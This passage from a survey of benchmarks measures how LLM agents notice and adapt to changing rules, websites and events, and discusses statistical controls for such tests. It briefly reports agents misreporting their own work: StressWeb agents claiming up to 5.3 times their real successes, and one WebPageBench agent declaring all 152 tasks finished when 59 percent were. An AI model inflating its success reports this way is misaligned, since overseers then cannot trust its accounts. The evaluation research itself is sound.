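| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 12.4 | 28.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 4.1 |

The rule change lowered the scores of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B by 13 to 15 points over the whole episode. The two weakest models' scores barely fell because those models had hardly learned the first rule.

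GPT-6 Sol also lost almost nothing, but for a different reason. It ran 99 distinct test cases per episode when the rule changed and 57 when it didn't. At most seven of the extra 42 came from counting repeated cases twice. The rest suggest that it often detected a problem and ran more tests to find the cause.

More evidence didn't always help. When Qwen3.8-27B could see its past cases, it ran 17 tests of its own per episode instead of 42, almost stopped rechecking old results, and scored 3.9 points lower. It seems to have relied on an outdated record, much as some agents with memory did in Li and colleagues' changing online shop.

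Forcing agents to experiment didn't help either. GPT-6 Luna went from 23 test cases to 68, and its score fell slightly. *AdaExploreBench* concludes that agents choose uninformative experiments. That fits the results, but the benchmark doesn't directly measure the quality of experiments, and an agent might run pointless ones just to satisfy the requirement.

### What the agents thought had changed

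*AdaExploreBench* scores how well an agent identifies the change by comparing its descriptions of the rule before and after. A complete answer has three parts: the quantity that stopped mattering, the one that replaced it, and the one whose effect reversed. The score, known as F1, combines the share of the agent's reported changes that are correct (precision) with the share of the true changes that it reports (recall):

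F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that gets the replacement right but misses the reversal has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its F1 is 0.8. Because F1 gives this partial credit, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 63.7 percent even though it identified all three parts in fewer than one episode in five.

| Model | Change recognition (average F1) | All three parts correct | Identical reports before and after |
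|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.7% | 19.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.6% | 17.6% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.5% | 14.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9% | 2.4% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10.0% | 0.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

Overall, 36.3 percent of reports were identical, but the share varied widely between models. A changed report is weak evidence that a model noticed the change. Llama-3.1-8B gave a different description in two-thirds of episodes but almost never described the actual change, so it was probably just inconsistent. Identical reports from a model that had learned the first rule well are much better evidence that it missed the change.

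Agents had the most trouble with reversals, identifying only 10.8 percent of them, compared with 33.5 percent of the parts that involved replacing one quantity with another. To get a reversal right, an agent has to know the direction of the effect both before and after the change, so some of these failures come from mistakes about the first rule.

In the factory episode, however, GPT-6 Sol noticed that something had changed but worked out only half of the new rule. It had correctly worked out the first rule, under which rising output on a production line called for milder action. After the change, rising output called for stronger action. The agent ran two tests that differed only in this trend. With output rising instead of falling, the payoff for overtime rose from −0.08 to 0.12, and the payoff for the milder option of rearranging the sequence fell from 0.67 to 0.51. This was direct evidence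 of the reversal, but the agent's final report named the new quantity correctly and still gave the old direction for the trend.

### Games in which the world shifts

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) built a grid game that changes during play. The agent sees only a small area around itself and has to collect three keys and open a door. Every 25 steps, the game can change how reliably the agent moves and how fast it uses energy. Every 50 steps, it can move the agent to another square, and at step 100 the agent's actions become less reliable or use more energy. Dangerous squares also spread. These changes happen within an episode, whereas the Monopoly evaluation changed its rules between games.

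Gemini 3 Pro won 50 percent of 50 games on the smallest grid and 38 percent on the largest. From the smallest grid to the largest, the win rate fell from 48 to 26 percent for GPT-5.2, from 48 to 32 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 34 to 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. Qwen3-235B won one game out of 150.

The study provides little evidence about whether agents notice changes. The prompt warns the agent that the world can change, and the game's log can include a plain description of a shift. The main results are wins, scores and numbers of steps, which don't show whether the agent noticed a change. Many wins may not have required much adaptation either. The four stronger models' winning games lasted between 23 and 85 steps on average, depending on the model and the grid, so the typical win came before the agent's own abilities changed at step 100. GPT-5 mini's wins on the smallest grid averaged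 23 steps, so they typically came before even the first scheduled shift.

Some losses were probably due to bad luck. By default, the map shows only two of the three keys. The agent has to find the third in a hidden square or get it from one of two special squares, which each give a key at most half the time.

To separate the causes, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka turned off every difficulty except one and varied its strength. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game moved it every ten steps, perhaps because this showed it more of the map. But each result comes from only five games, and a player that wins 55 percent of the time would win all five about one time in 20. The experiment suggests that a disruption can help an agent, but it is too small to measure how much.

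In an earlier and even broader proposal, *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue for testing AI systems on a constantly renewed supply of games that the systems can't have seen before. Besides how well a system plays, they want evaluators to measure how quickly it builds an accurate model of how a game works, and how that model develops. The paper reports no experiments.

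Their definition covers games whose rules are "initially unknown, hidden, or dynamically changing", so changes during play are allowed but not required. A new game with fixed rules tests how fast an agent learns. To test whether the agent gives up something it has learned when that is no longer true, the designers must also change a rule partway through. New games would help with the weakness of card sorting, since a model can't predict from its training when the rules of an unfamiliar game are likely to change.

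## Web pages that change and events that overturn a plan

Websites have unwritten rules too, and an agent that books hotels through a browser relies on many of them, such as the rule that a single click is enough to press a button. At each step, the agent's harness gives it a screenshot, a text description of the page's elements, or both, and the agent replies with an action such as clicking a button or filling in a field.

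Evaluators who run the website can change its code. Otherwise, they can use a *proxy*, a program that relays pages from the site to the browser and changes some of them.

### Six disturbances on ten websites

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 tasks on ten simulated websites, including a shop, a calendar and a ride-hailing service. Agents attempted every task on the normal site and under six disturbances, with a limit of 100 steps per run. The table shows averages over eight models: GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.6V, Qwen3-VL-235B, and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5. A checkpoint is a milestone within a task, such as reaching the right page.

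| Condition | What the agent faces | Checkpoints passed | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal site | No disturbance | 53.9% | 62 |
| Noisy code | Split-up text and decoy elements in the page's code | 49.8% | 64 |
| Distorted layout | Resized text, and rotated or moved elements | 45.8% | 64 |
| Failed actions | A 35 percent chance that a click or text entry has no effect | 46.1% | 67 |
| Pop-ups | Windows that interrupt the task | 43.0% | 73 |
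| Double-click, with notice | Some buttons need a double-click, and text on the page says so | 31.3% | 87 |
| Double-click, no notice | The same buttons, without the text | 26.2% | 91 |

Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in every condition. They took 7 steps on the normal site and 10.3 when actions could fail. They probably just retried the actions that failed. If each action works 65% of the time, repeating it until it works takes 1/0.65 = 1.54 attempts on average, which predicts 10.8 steps.

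The double-click rule was the hardest for agents. A single click selects an item but doesn't open it, which gives agents that weren't shown the notice some evidence that the usual rule doesn't hold. They often clicked again anyway. In 96 percent of the double-click runs without the notice, agents performed the same action at least twice in a row, compared with 58 percent on the normal site, and one agent did so 92 times in a row. Agents also judged their own results poorly, in the worst case claiming 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

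The notice resembles Singh and colleagues' disclosed condition and also tells the agent how to respond. It recovered only 5.1 of the 27.7 points lost, or 18 percent, while their notes recovered 72 percent on average. One likely reason is that Singh and colleagues put the note in the agent's instructions, whereas an agent has to pick out a notice on a web page from everything else on the page. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each gained about 10 points from the notice, but GLM-4.6V gained almost nothing. An agent also needs a double-click among its available actions, but the prompt printed in the paper abbreviates the list of actions, so it is unclear whether every agent had one.

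### Error pages and blocked buttons

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) uses a proxy to disturb three existing benchmarks: WebArena (simulated sites), REAL (replicas of popular sites) and WebVoyager (live sites). In one condition, pages took ten seconds to load and then showed a connection error. A person would refresh the page, but the agents, which all used GPT-4o, often declared the task infeasible. Their WebArena runs fell from an average of 12.6 steps to 3.2.

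Kara and colleagues then told the agents to refresh after a temporary error.

| Benchmark | No fault | Network errors | Network errors, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% |

An agent that calls a task infeasible because of an error page has noticed the error but failed to recover from it. With the same model, an instruction to refresh the page after an error restored nearly all of the lost success on WebVoyager but none on REAL. However, the two agents used different harnesses. Before the new instruction, WebVoyager's harness sent the agent to Google after an error.

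Slow scripts are harder to notice. If the code behind a button arrives ten seconds late, the page can look almost normal while the button does nothing. If the agent reloads the page, that is a useful sign that it suspects a fault. On REAL's 112 tasks, GPT-4o reloaded pages 46 times, Qwen2.5-VL 37 times, and GPT-OSS, which couldn't see screenshots, 15 times.

An agent can also notice a problem too late. In another test on REAL, a pop-up offered free bitcoin and led to an unrelated website. GPT-4o clicked it in 109 of 112 tasks. It reported at the start of only three runs that it couldn't do the task, but did so later in 88, after the pop-up had taken it to the wrong site.

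A pop-up can stop an agent without being deceptive. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) mainly tests whether procedures that agents have learned still work after a site changes. Its 355 tasks use GitLab, the shop-management program Magento and the publishing program WordPress. In one test, an overlay covered the page and intercepted every click until the agent dismissed it, after which it did not return during that run. The overlay cut average success from 41.0 to 18.7 percent across four methods of learning procedures, tested with DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Changing the page's appearance and code cut average success only to 35.2 percent.

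In one run with GPT-5 mini, the agent had to find product reviews containing the word "decent", which normally took three or four steps. Its clicks on the reviews link kept timing out. It stopped to ask whether it could proceed, so it had evidently noticed a problem, but it never closed the overlay and finished without an answer. Of 29 Magento tasks that this agent solved without the overlay but failed with it, 26 ended at the step limit.

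### Older designs and different date pickers

Some benchmarks test the agent on different versions of a whole site. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) recreates an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs each, modelled on different periods of the web. The designs differ in layout, code and the steps a task requires, but the data stay the same. There are 231 goals, each paired with six designs, for a total of 1,386 tasks, and the agent sees one design per run.

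The effect of the design depended on how the agent saw the page. Depending on the design, Qwen-3 VL 8B succeeded in 2.6 to 21.4 percent of tasks when it saw a screenshot with numbered labels, and in 19.4 to 27.5 percent when it saw a text outline. Redesigns usually alter a page's appearance more than its structure. Ishmam and Marino tested only small models, with at most 12 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the best agents.

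Training could also make an agent depend on one design. When Qwen-3 4B was trained only on the oldest design, its success rate on that design rose from 22.0 to 23.0 percent, but its success rate on a present-day design fell from 18.8 to 9.7 percent.

A redesign changes many things at once, which makes a failure hard to trace. Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026), in *WebPageBench*, made smaller changes. On one of their six Russian-language sites, for example, the traveller picks a departure date from a pop-up calendar in one version and types it into a date field in another. The benchmark has 65 original tasks and 87 variants, of which 82 replace exactly one control. Whichever control the agent uses, the site records the same event, such as the selection of a particular date, and a task succeeds if the log contains all the required events. For a given control,

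sensitivity gap = success on the original tasks − success on their variants

The published results pool originals and variants, so they don't yet show how much any control matters. An agent's own report can also be unreliable. In these results, one agent declared all 152 tasks finished, but only 59 percent were finished according to the log.

### What the agent has seen before the change

Only some of these disturbances happen while the agent is working.

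| Benchmark | Fixed for the whole run | Happens during the run |
|---|---|---|
| StressWeb | Layout, page code, double-click rule | Pop-ups, failed actions |
| WebPageBench | Type of control, colour theme | None |
| SkillShift-Bench | Site version or theme, appearance and code | Blocking overlay |
| WAREX | None | Delays, error pages, late scripts, pop-ups |
| TimeWarp | Design of the site | Pop-up adverts in one design of the shop |

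A disturbance listed in the last column isn't necessarily a mid-episode change. In StressWeb, actions fail at the same rate throughout the task, so the environment is equally unreliable from start to finish. An overlay on the first page may appear before the agent acts. WAREX can time a fault precisely, such as on the third load of a certain page, but Kara and colleagues don't state the schedule for their main tests of network and server errors. The short WebArena runs suggest that many of those errors came early.

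When the page is altered before the first step, the agent never sees the original in that run, so a comparison with clean runs can't show whether or how quickly it notices a change. A lower score shows that the altered page was harder for the agent, perhaps only because the search box is hard to find or the task takes more clicks. An unchanged score is also ambiguous, because the agent may have handled the page without regarding it as unusual.

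None of the five papers reports an experiment that moves or relabels a site's ordinary elements halfway through a run, but an evaluator could combine their methods to do so. For example, the evaluator could serve one of TimeWarp's designs for the agent's first two visits to a page, then use a proxy like WAREX to switch designs on the third, keeping the data and the goal the same.

Such a test would affect agents differently depending on how they work. Suppose the "Pay" and "Cancel" buttons on a hotel site swap places after the agent has booked one room. An agent that replays a saved procedure and clicks the same positions would cancel its second booking. If it instead read the labels at every step, it would complete the booking even if it never noticed the swap. To also measure whether the agent notices, the evaluator could let it report problems with the site and check whether it mentions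 the buttons.

### A trigger that breaks the plan

A page can stay exactly as it was while the facts behind it change. Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STT-Arena*, wrote 227 tasks in which an event upsets the agent's plan, such as a road closure, an expired booking or a broken-down warehouse. Each event has a *trigger* with two parts: a condition c, which depends on the state of the simulated world, the time and the place, and an effect e, which changes that state or the available tools. If s is the current state and x the time and place, then

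when c(s, x) = 1, the state changes from s to e(s).

In the Lisbon task, c could be "the agent has paid for the flight" and e could be "the Belém has no rooms left". The event then always occurs after the agent has committed to its plan, however many steps that took.

In one example, a van has set off to deliver insulin to a clinic when an emergency order shortens the clinic's opening hours. The agent will see the new hours only if it looks them up again. It can then recover by reassigning the delivery to a faster vehicle on a direct route.

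A language model wrote the tasks, so Hui and colleagues checked each trigger. A planning agent wrote a sequence of tool calls as if nothing would change. A second agent then ran that sequence with the trigger in place and confirmed that the event happened on schedule, had the intended effect and stopped the original plan from reaching the goal. Another model and three human annotators reviewed the tasks afterwards.

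This procedure confirms that the old plan fails, but it gives weaker evidence that another plan will work. The task design lists the steps needed to recover, but none of the three checks on the trigger runs those steps to the end, so some supposedly solvable tasks may have no solution. In a separate test of three models, the best one solved fewer than half the tasks, given eight attempts at each.

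Thirty of the 227 tasks are impossible by design, and the agent passes these by recognising that they are impossible and telling the simulated user. Hui and colleagues tested twenty existing models, with three runs per task. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, had a success rate of 35.39 percent. The table gives success rates in percent for six of the models.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
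|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8 | 31.3 | 23.7 | 52.2 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9 | 29.9 | 24.3 | 52.2 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.6 | 30.4 | 21.5 | 52.2 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6 | 27.9 | 15.8 | 63.3 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.1 | 11.4 | 11.3 | 30.0 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.7 | 13.4 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 12.9 |

Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by the equivalent of two tasks, too small a lead to rank them. The overall score also combines the ability to solve tasks with the ability to recognise impossible ones. On solvable tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 32.8 percent and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 27.4 percent, so DeepSeek's skill at recognising impossible tasks narrows the gap between their overall scores. An agent that told the user every task was impossible would presumably pass all 30 impossible tasks and score 13.2 percent overall, more than GPT-5.4-mini and two of the other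 models. It would be useful to also know how many solvable tasks each model wrongly called impossible.

The prompt contains no warning that anything may change, although it includes an instruction to prefer looking things up before making changes. It also allows only one plain-text reply, "Task Completed". An agent that finds the task impossible has to use a separate tool to tell the user, and some agents may have recognised the problem without reporting it.

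### Removing the triggers and the user

To find out how much of the difficulty came from the events, Hui and colleagues removed the triggers and rebuilt the success tests around the original plans. All four models they compared did better, and their ranking changed, so performance on the static tasks did not reliably predict performance on the changing ones. The drop from the static score is also better evidence about adaptation than the 35.39 percent, since some runs would have failed without any event.

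Performance also depended on the type of event. Models did fairly well when a deadline passed or a vehicle turned out to be at the wrong depot, but badly when priorities changed, a route closed, or one failure led to others elsewhere.

Hui and colleagues also tested agents without the simulated user, and every model's score fell. They argue that conversation with the user helps agents choose a plan and stick to it, and that without it agents more often get stuck repeating themselves. But the user can also tell the agent about the change. In the insulin example, the user knows the clinic's new hours and gives them if the agent asks. Removing the user therefore also makes the event harder to discover. Unless the researchers also changed the grading, agents couldn't pass the impossible tasks either, because they would have nobody to tell.

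### Three patterns of failure

Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and described three recurring patterns. They illustrated each pattern with one run but didn't count how often the pattern occurred.

They call the first pattern *stale-state execution*, or acting on an outdated picture of the world. In their example, an agent had to arrange irrigation for a field. It looked for an existing schedule, got an error indicating that there wasn't one, and tried more than twenty other names for it instead of creating a schedule. This is a poor illustration, because nothing in the published account shows that a schedule existed and then disappeared, so the agent may have been wrong from the start.

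The second is misdiagnosis. An agent was booking a flight from Shanghai to Paris through Amsterdam when a new rule required the passenger to have a transit visa. The airline's tool returned a message that the passenger was ineligible for the route. The agent assumed it had entered something incorrectly and tried different spellings of the passenger and flight numbers. Still without working out the cause, it switched to a route through Frankfurt, where the same rule applied.

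In the third pattern, the agent adapts but doesn't check the result. One agent had to deliver 500 doses of vaccine. When the first warehouse lost its refrigeration, the agent found 320 doses at a second and sent them. The tool confirmed the dispatch, so the agent declared the task complete, although a third warehouse held another 200 doses. Comparing the number of doses sent with the number ordered would have helped. Telling the agent about the breakdown sooner probably wouldn't have, since it had already noticed and understood the problem.

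### Events that arrive with a notification

The passenger's agent got an error message, but nothing prompted the insulin agent to check the opening hours again. An agent can miss the second kind of event just by not checking. Evaluators can make an event easier to notice by sending the agent a notification.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a cab service. Events happen on their own schedule, and the clock keeps running while the model generates a response. Evaluators can set a *notification policy*, which determines which events trigger an alert to the agent. Before each call to the model, the harness adds any waiting notifications to the model's input. In the main experiments, the agent received alerts about high-priority events but could find minor ones only by opening the relevant app.

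In one task, the user is meeting a friend, Kaida, to view a property, and asks the agent to update the calendar if she suggests another property or time. Her reply arrives while the agent is working. Because the user has told the agent what to watch for, the task tests whether the agent is ready for a possible change more than whether it can notice an unexpected one.

Another part of the benchmark takes 160 of the scenarios and adds failing tools, tools whose parameters change, and irrelevant events such as spam. Because of the spam, an agent that changes its plan after every notification will do badly.

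The benchmark has 1,120 scenarios. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, succeeded in 42 percent and Kimi K2 in 21 percent. GPT-5 failed on tasks with tight time limits, probably in part because its long reasoning used up the time. These overall scores are a poor measure of adaptation, since they include searches and long series of routine actions in which nothing unexpected happens.

The grader compares only the actions that change something, such as sending a message, with a list of required actions. Agents can therefore look things up any number of times without losing marks, although time still passes. The grader's results matched human labels in 98 percent of 450 test runs. They don't show whether an agent that took the right action had noticed the event, because the grader doesn't assess what the agent read or wrote on the way.

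Varying the notification policy would directly test whether an agent discovers events in time. Suppose the Belém cancels the user's reservation after the agent has booked it, and the hotel's email either appears as a notification or is left unread in the inbox. If the agent rebooked in 70 percent of runs with the notification and 45 percent without it (invented figures), the 25-point difference would come from cancellations it failed to discover in time. The 30 percent of runs that failed despite the notification would have other causes, such as the agent not realising what the email meant for the trip.

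A notification is also less helpful than the notes in the disclosed condition. It reports an event within the simulated world, may arrive among other messages, and may not identify what has changed for the task. For example, Kaida might write to suggest Thursday without mentioning that the calendar is now wrong.

Without a notification, some delay is unavoidable because an agent can't recheck everything after every step. If it checks the reservation every ten steps and the cancellation is equally likely at any point, it will find out about five steps late on average. More frequent checks shorten the delay but use time and steps. An agent with few checks to spare should make them just before actions it can't undo, such as paying for a non-refundable flight.

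## Other explanations for a low score and the controls that test them

An agent may succeed less often after its environment changes for many reasons other than poor adaptation. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. An agent should succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should report a success if and only if the agent succeeded. A low score after a change can mislead if the test fails either condition, but there is a control to test each of the main alternative explanations.

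| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The altered environment is harder for everyone | Agents that work in the altered environment from the first step |
| Earlier experience helps as well as hurts | Separate records of outdated and still-valid knowledge |
| The agent never encountered the change | A record of which runs touched the changed part |
| Results vary by chance | Repeated runs without a change |
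| Performance drifts over a long episode anyway | Unchanged runs of the same length |
| The agent was already bad at the task | A check of its success before the change |
| The step limit cut the recovery short | A higher limit in both conditions |
| Nobody could have reached the target | A simple switching rule, an ideal observer or human players |
| The tasks suit the model that helped to build them | Tasks checked by several models, or by none |
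| A model judge made mistakes | Hand-labelled samples from every agent |
| The agent expected a trick or recognised the test | The same prompt in unchanged runs, and a check for signs of recognition |

### A harder environment

When the price tool switched from dollars to pounds, the success rate of the agent that books one trip after another fell from 0.80 to 0.30 and later settled at 0.65, a lasting loss of 0.15. To find out how much of that loss comes from pounds being harder to work with, the evaluator can run an *altered-from-start control*, in which new copies of the agent get prices in pounds from their first trip. These copies have no dollar habits to give up. If they settle at 0.70, then

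0.80 − 0.65 = (0.80 − 0.70) + (0.70 − 0.65) = 0.10 + 0.05

Added difficulty accounts for 0.10 of the 0.15 loss and failure to adapt for 0.05. Without the control, the evaluator would have attributed the whole loss to failure to adapt, overstating it threefold. The evaluator needs to compare the immediate drop to 0.30 separately, with the new copies' score on their first trip in pounds, because the new copies also need time to learn.

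Evaluators can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a change that adds no difficulty. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a swap of door keys like the one in NovGrid requires different actions, but the new route is about as long and complex as the old one.

When the environment changes within a single episode, a low score can come from commitments the agent has already made as well as from its old plan. If the Belém hotel is full from the start, the agent can choose its flight with that in mind, but if the hotel sells out halfway through, the agent has already paid for the flight, and even a perfect agent may do worse. To separate the two effects, the evaluator can give the half-finished trip to a new copy of the agent, with the flight paid for and the Belém full but no earlier plan in its context. If this copy does worse than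 one that found the hotel full from the start, the difference comes from the commitments already made. If the original agent does worse still, the remaining difference comes from its old plan.

### When earlier experience helps

The subtraction works only if earlier experience only does harm. An agent that has booked trips in dollars may also have learned something useful, such as which hotel pages list hidden fees. Suppose this knowledge raises its success rate by 0.08 and its dollar habits lower it by 0.13. The subtraction still gives 0.05, less than half the harm the habits did. If the knowledge raised the rate by 0.18 instead, the agent would settle at 0.75 and its "failure to adapt" would be −0.05. Something similar happened with Pakdamansavoji's robots, which handled some visual changes better when the changes came mid-motion, probably because the robots had already made progress.

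*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how much old experience can help. Its benchmark, ReScopeBench, has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as cinema booking and hospital appointments, with 26 unannounced changes between them. Each of 20 models worked through every series of tasks twice, once keeping its notes and records and once losing them after each task. The second run resembles a control in which the application is altered from the start, because the agent has no outdated notes, but the agent also forgets whatever it learns about the altered application.

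Agents scored much higher when they kept notes. GPT-6 Astra averaged 77.5 points out of 100 with notes and 25.9 without. On the first affected task after a change, when its notes were partly outdated, it averaged 42.1. All 20 models scored higher on these tasks with notes than they averaged over the whole series without them. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different tasks, but the old notes apparently helped more than they hurt. ReScopeBench also limits how much an agent can search, which makes notes especially useful.

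A better approach is to check outdated and still-valid knowledge separately. Huang and colleagues followed 487 cases in which an agent's notes had been correct before a change. After the first affected task, the notes contained 21.5 percent of the new information that should have replaced the old, and by the fourth they contained 64.6 percent. Meanwhile, 88 to 91 percent of the still-valid information remained correct. The agents were much better at keeping valid information than at replacing outdated information, a difference that a single success rate would not show.

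### Runs that never met the change

An agent can also be slow to update because it hasn't yet seen the new information. In ReScopeBench's simulated file system, Huang and colleagues recorded when agents opened a listing that showed the new values. After the first affected task, the agents' notes were right about 13 of the 122 changed facts tracked across the 20 models, or 11 percent. But the agents hadn't yet opened the listing for 101 of those facts. Of the 21 new values they had seen, they had 13 right, or 62 percent. Three tasks later, they had seen 118 and had 92 right. In 14 of the other 26 cases, an agent had updated the fact correctly and then lost it.

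Records of whether the agent encountered the change also matter for tests of single tasks. In the altered terminal tasks built by Singh and colleagues, a model never touched the changed part in up to 10 percent of its failed runs, so those runs can't be failures to adapt.

Dropping the runs that never reached the change can introduce a new error, however. Suppose half of an agent's runs get as far as the hotel search, and 80 percent of those succeed while all the others fail. Its success rate without a change is 40 percent. If the evaluator makes a harmless change to the hotel search, the runs that encounter it will still succeed 80 percent of the time, so the change will seem to have doubled the agent's success rate. To correct for this, the evaluator has to compare them with only the unchanged runs that also reached the hotel search.

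### How many runs rule out chance

Agents often get different results on the same task even when nothing has changed. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) ten times each on 500 programming tasks, in two harnesses and at two randomness settings. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Turning off the models' deliberate randomness did not make the results repeatable.

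Results on individual tasks are even less stable. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of tasks in an average run, but only 15.5 percent in all five attempts. One success in the original environment and one failure in the altered one are therefore very weak evidence about any particular task. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when Qwen3.5 models worked on four scientific tasks. About 54 percent of the variation in scores among genuine attempts came from repeating the same set-up, and the rest came from changing factors such as the model, the instructions and the time limit.

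Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a fall in success from 63 to 53 percent. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive and 80 percent *power*, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of this size, the number of runs needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.63 and p₂ = 0.53, this gives 7.84 × 0.482 / 0.01, or about 380 runs per condition. The evaluator would need about 1,370 runs per condition to detect a smaller difference, such as the one between 0.70 and 0.65 that would confirm the 0.05 failure to adapt in the trip-booking example.

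These numbers assume that every run is independent, but runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together because some tasks are harder than others. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring this with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of all variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. If each condition uses its own tasks, with m runs of each, the evaluator has to multiply the number of runs by

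1 + (m − 1) × ICC

If the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.2 and each task is run five times, matching the information from 380 independent runs takes about 680 runs, spread over 137 tasks. With only 24 tasks, no number of repeats would be enough, because 24 tasks can never provide more information than 24 / 0.2 = 120 independent runs.

Kraishan had 384 fault-free runs, but they were repeated runs of 24 tasks. If the runs had been independent, the margin of error on the 63.3 percent would have been about 5 points either way. Allowing for the repeated tasks, Kraishan puts it at about 10 points, so the 384 runs gave about as precise an estimate as 88 independent ones would have.

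Using the same tasks in both conditions helps a good deal, because the evaluator can compare success task by task and differences in difficulty between tasks don't skew the comparison. But a change may greatly reduce success on some tasks and barely affect others, so adding new tasks is usually better than repeating a few.

### Drift over a long episode

An agent may do worse late in a long task because its context has filled with old results, or better because it has had practice. The control for both is a run of the same length in which the environment stays the same, like the no-shift branch in Ye's calendar test.

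Suppose the rate for agents that book every trip in dollars falls from 0.80 to 0.76 by the end of the series. If all the other rates were also measured at that point, ordinary decline accounts for 0.04 of the 0.15 loss (0.80 to 0.76), added difficulty for 0.06 (0.76 to 0.70) and failure to adapt for 0.05 (0.70 to 0.65).

Fatigue can exaggerate the loss in score after a change, and practice can hide it. In the ReScopeBench series with three changes, average scores over the four tasks following each change rose from 68.6 to 70.5 to 72.5. Huang and colleagues point out that the tasks and the changes also differed, so the rise may not mean that the agents were learning to adapt.

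### Weak skills, floors and ceilings

An agent that can't book a trip in dollars will also fail when the currency changes to pounds, so evaluators need to check that each agent can do the original task. Singh and colleagues keep only tasks that GPT-5.5 can solve, but weaker models may still fail them. On TB-Lite, Mistral-Large-3 solved only 32.4 percent of the original tasks.

The runs used to check that an agent can solve the original tasks have to be separate from the runs used to compare its performance with and without a change. Suppose an agent has a 60 percent chance of solving each task, whether or not the environment changes. If the evaluator keeps only the tasks the agent solved in one trial run and then tests it on the altered versions, its success rate will seem to fall from 100 to 60 percent. New runs of the original tasks would also have given a 60 percent success rate.

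Points lost and the share of success lost can rank models differently, as they did on Terminal-Bench 2. For four of the models on TB-Lite, the table also gives the fall in the odds of success (the number of successes per failure).

| Model | Original → altered | Points lost | Share of success lost | Odds of success divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% → 71.7% | 21.5 | 23% | 5.4 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 83.6% → 58.3% | 25.3 | 30% | 3.6 |
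| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.2% → 49.3% | 20.8 | 30% | 2.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 32.4% → 10.3% | 22.1 | 68% | 4.2 |

Which model declined most depends on the measure: Kimi-2.6 lost the most points, Mistral-Large-3 lost the largest share of its original success rate, and GPT-5.5 had the largest drop in its odds of success. Mistral-Large-3 started near the floor and could lose at most 32.4 points. GPT-5.5 started near the ceiling, where the original score doesn't distinguish tasks it solved easily from tasks it barely solved. Two models could both score 97 percent on easy tasks and then score differently on altered ones simply because one is more skilled.

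No formula can fix this, because a formula can't show how the models would have compared from the same starting point. Evaluators should publish both success rates and, where possible, compare models on tasks they solved about equally often in the original environment.

### Step limits

Recovering usually takes extra steps, so an agent may run out of tool calls in the altered environment even if the limit was high enough for the original one. In Kraishan's experiment, the share of runs that reached this limit was 8.5 percentage points higher with a renamed parameter than with no fault, and the share that ended in the expected state was 4.1 points lower. The limit alone could therefore explain the whole drop.

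To test this, the evaluator can raise the limit in both conditions until success stops improving. Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes and found that extra time helped only if the agent knew enough about the task or had a capable enough model. In Singh and colleagues' Endless Terminals tasks, Mistral-Large-3 ended 31 percent of its altered runs immediately after a failed or incomplete step. In at least some of these runs it still had turns left, so a higher limit wouldn't have kept it from stopping.

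Scores also depend on how a benchmark counts unfinished runs. Wiedmann and colleagues give no score to an agent that runs out of time, which is reasonable for studying the quality of finished answers but would be misleading in a test of recovery. Suppose an agent finishes 90 of 100 runs before a change and succeeds in 72, then finishes 60 of 100 after it and succeeds in 48. Its success rate among finished runs is 80 percent both times, but if unfinished runs count as failures, the rate falls from 72 to 48 percent.

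### Targets within reach

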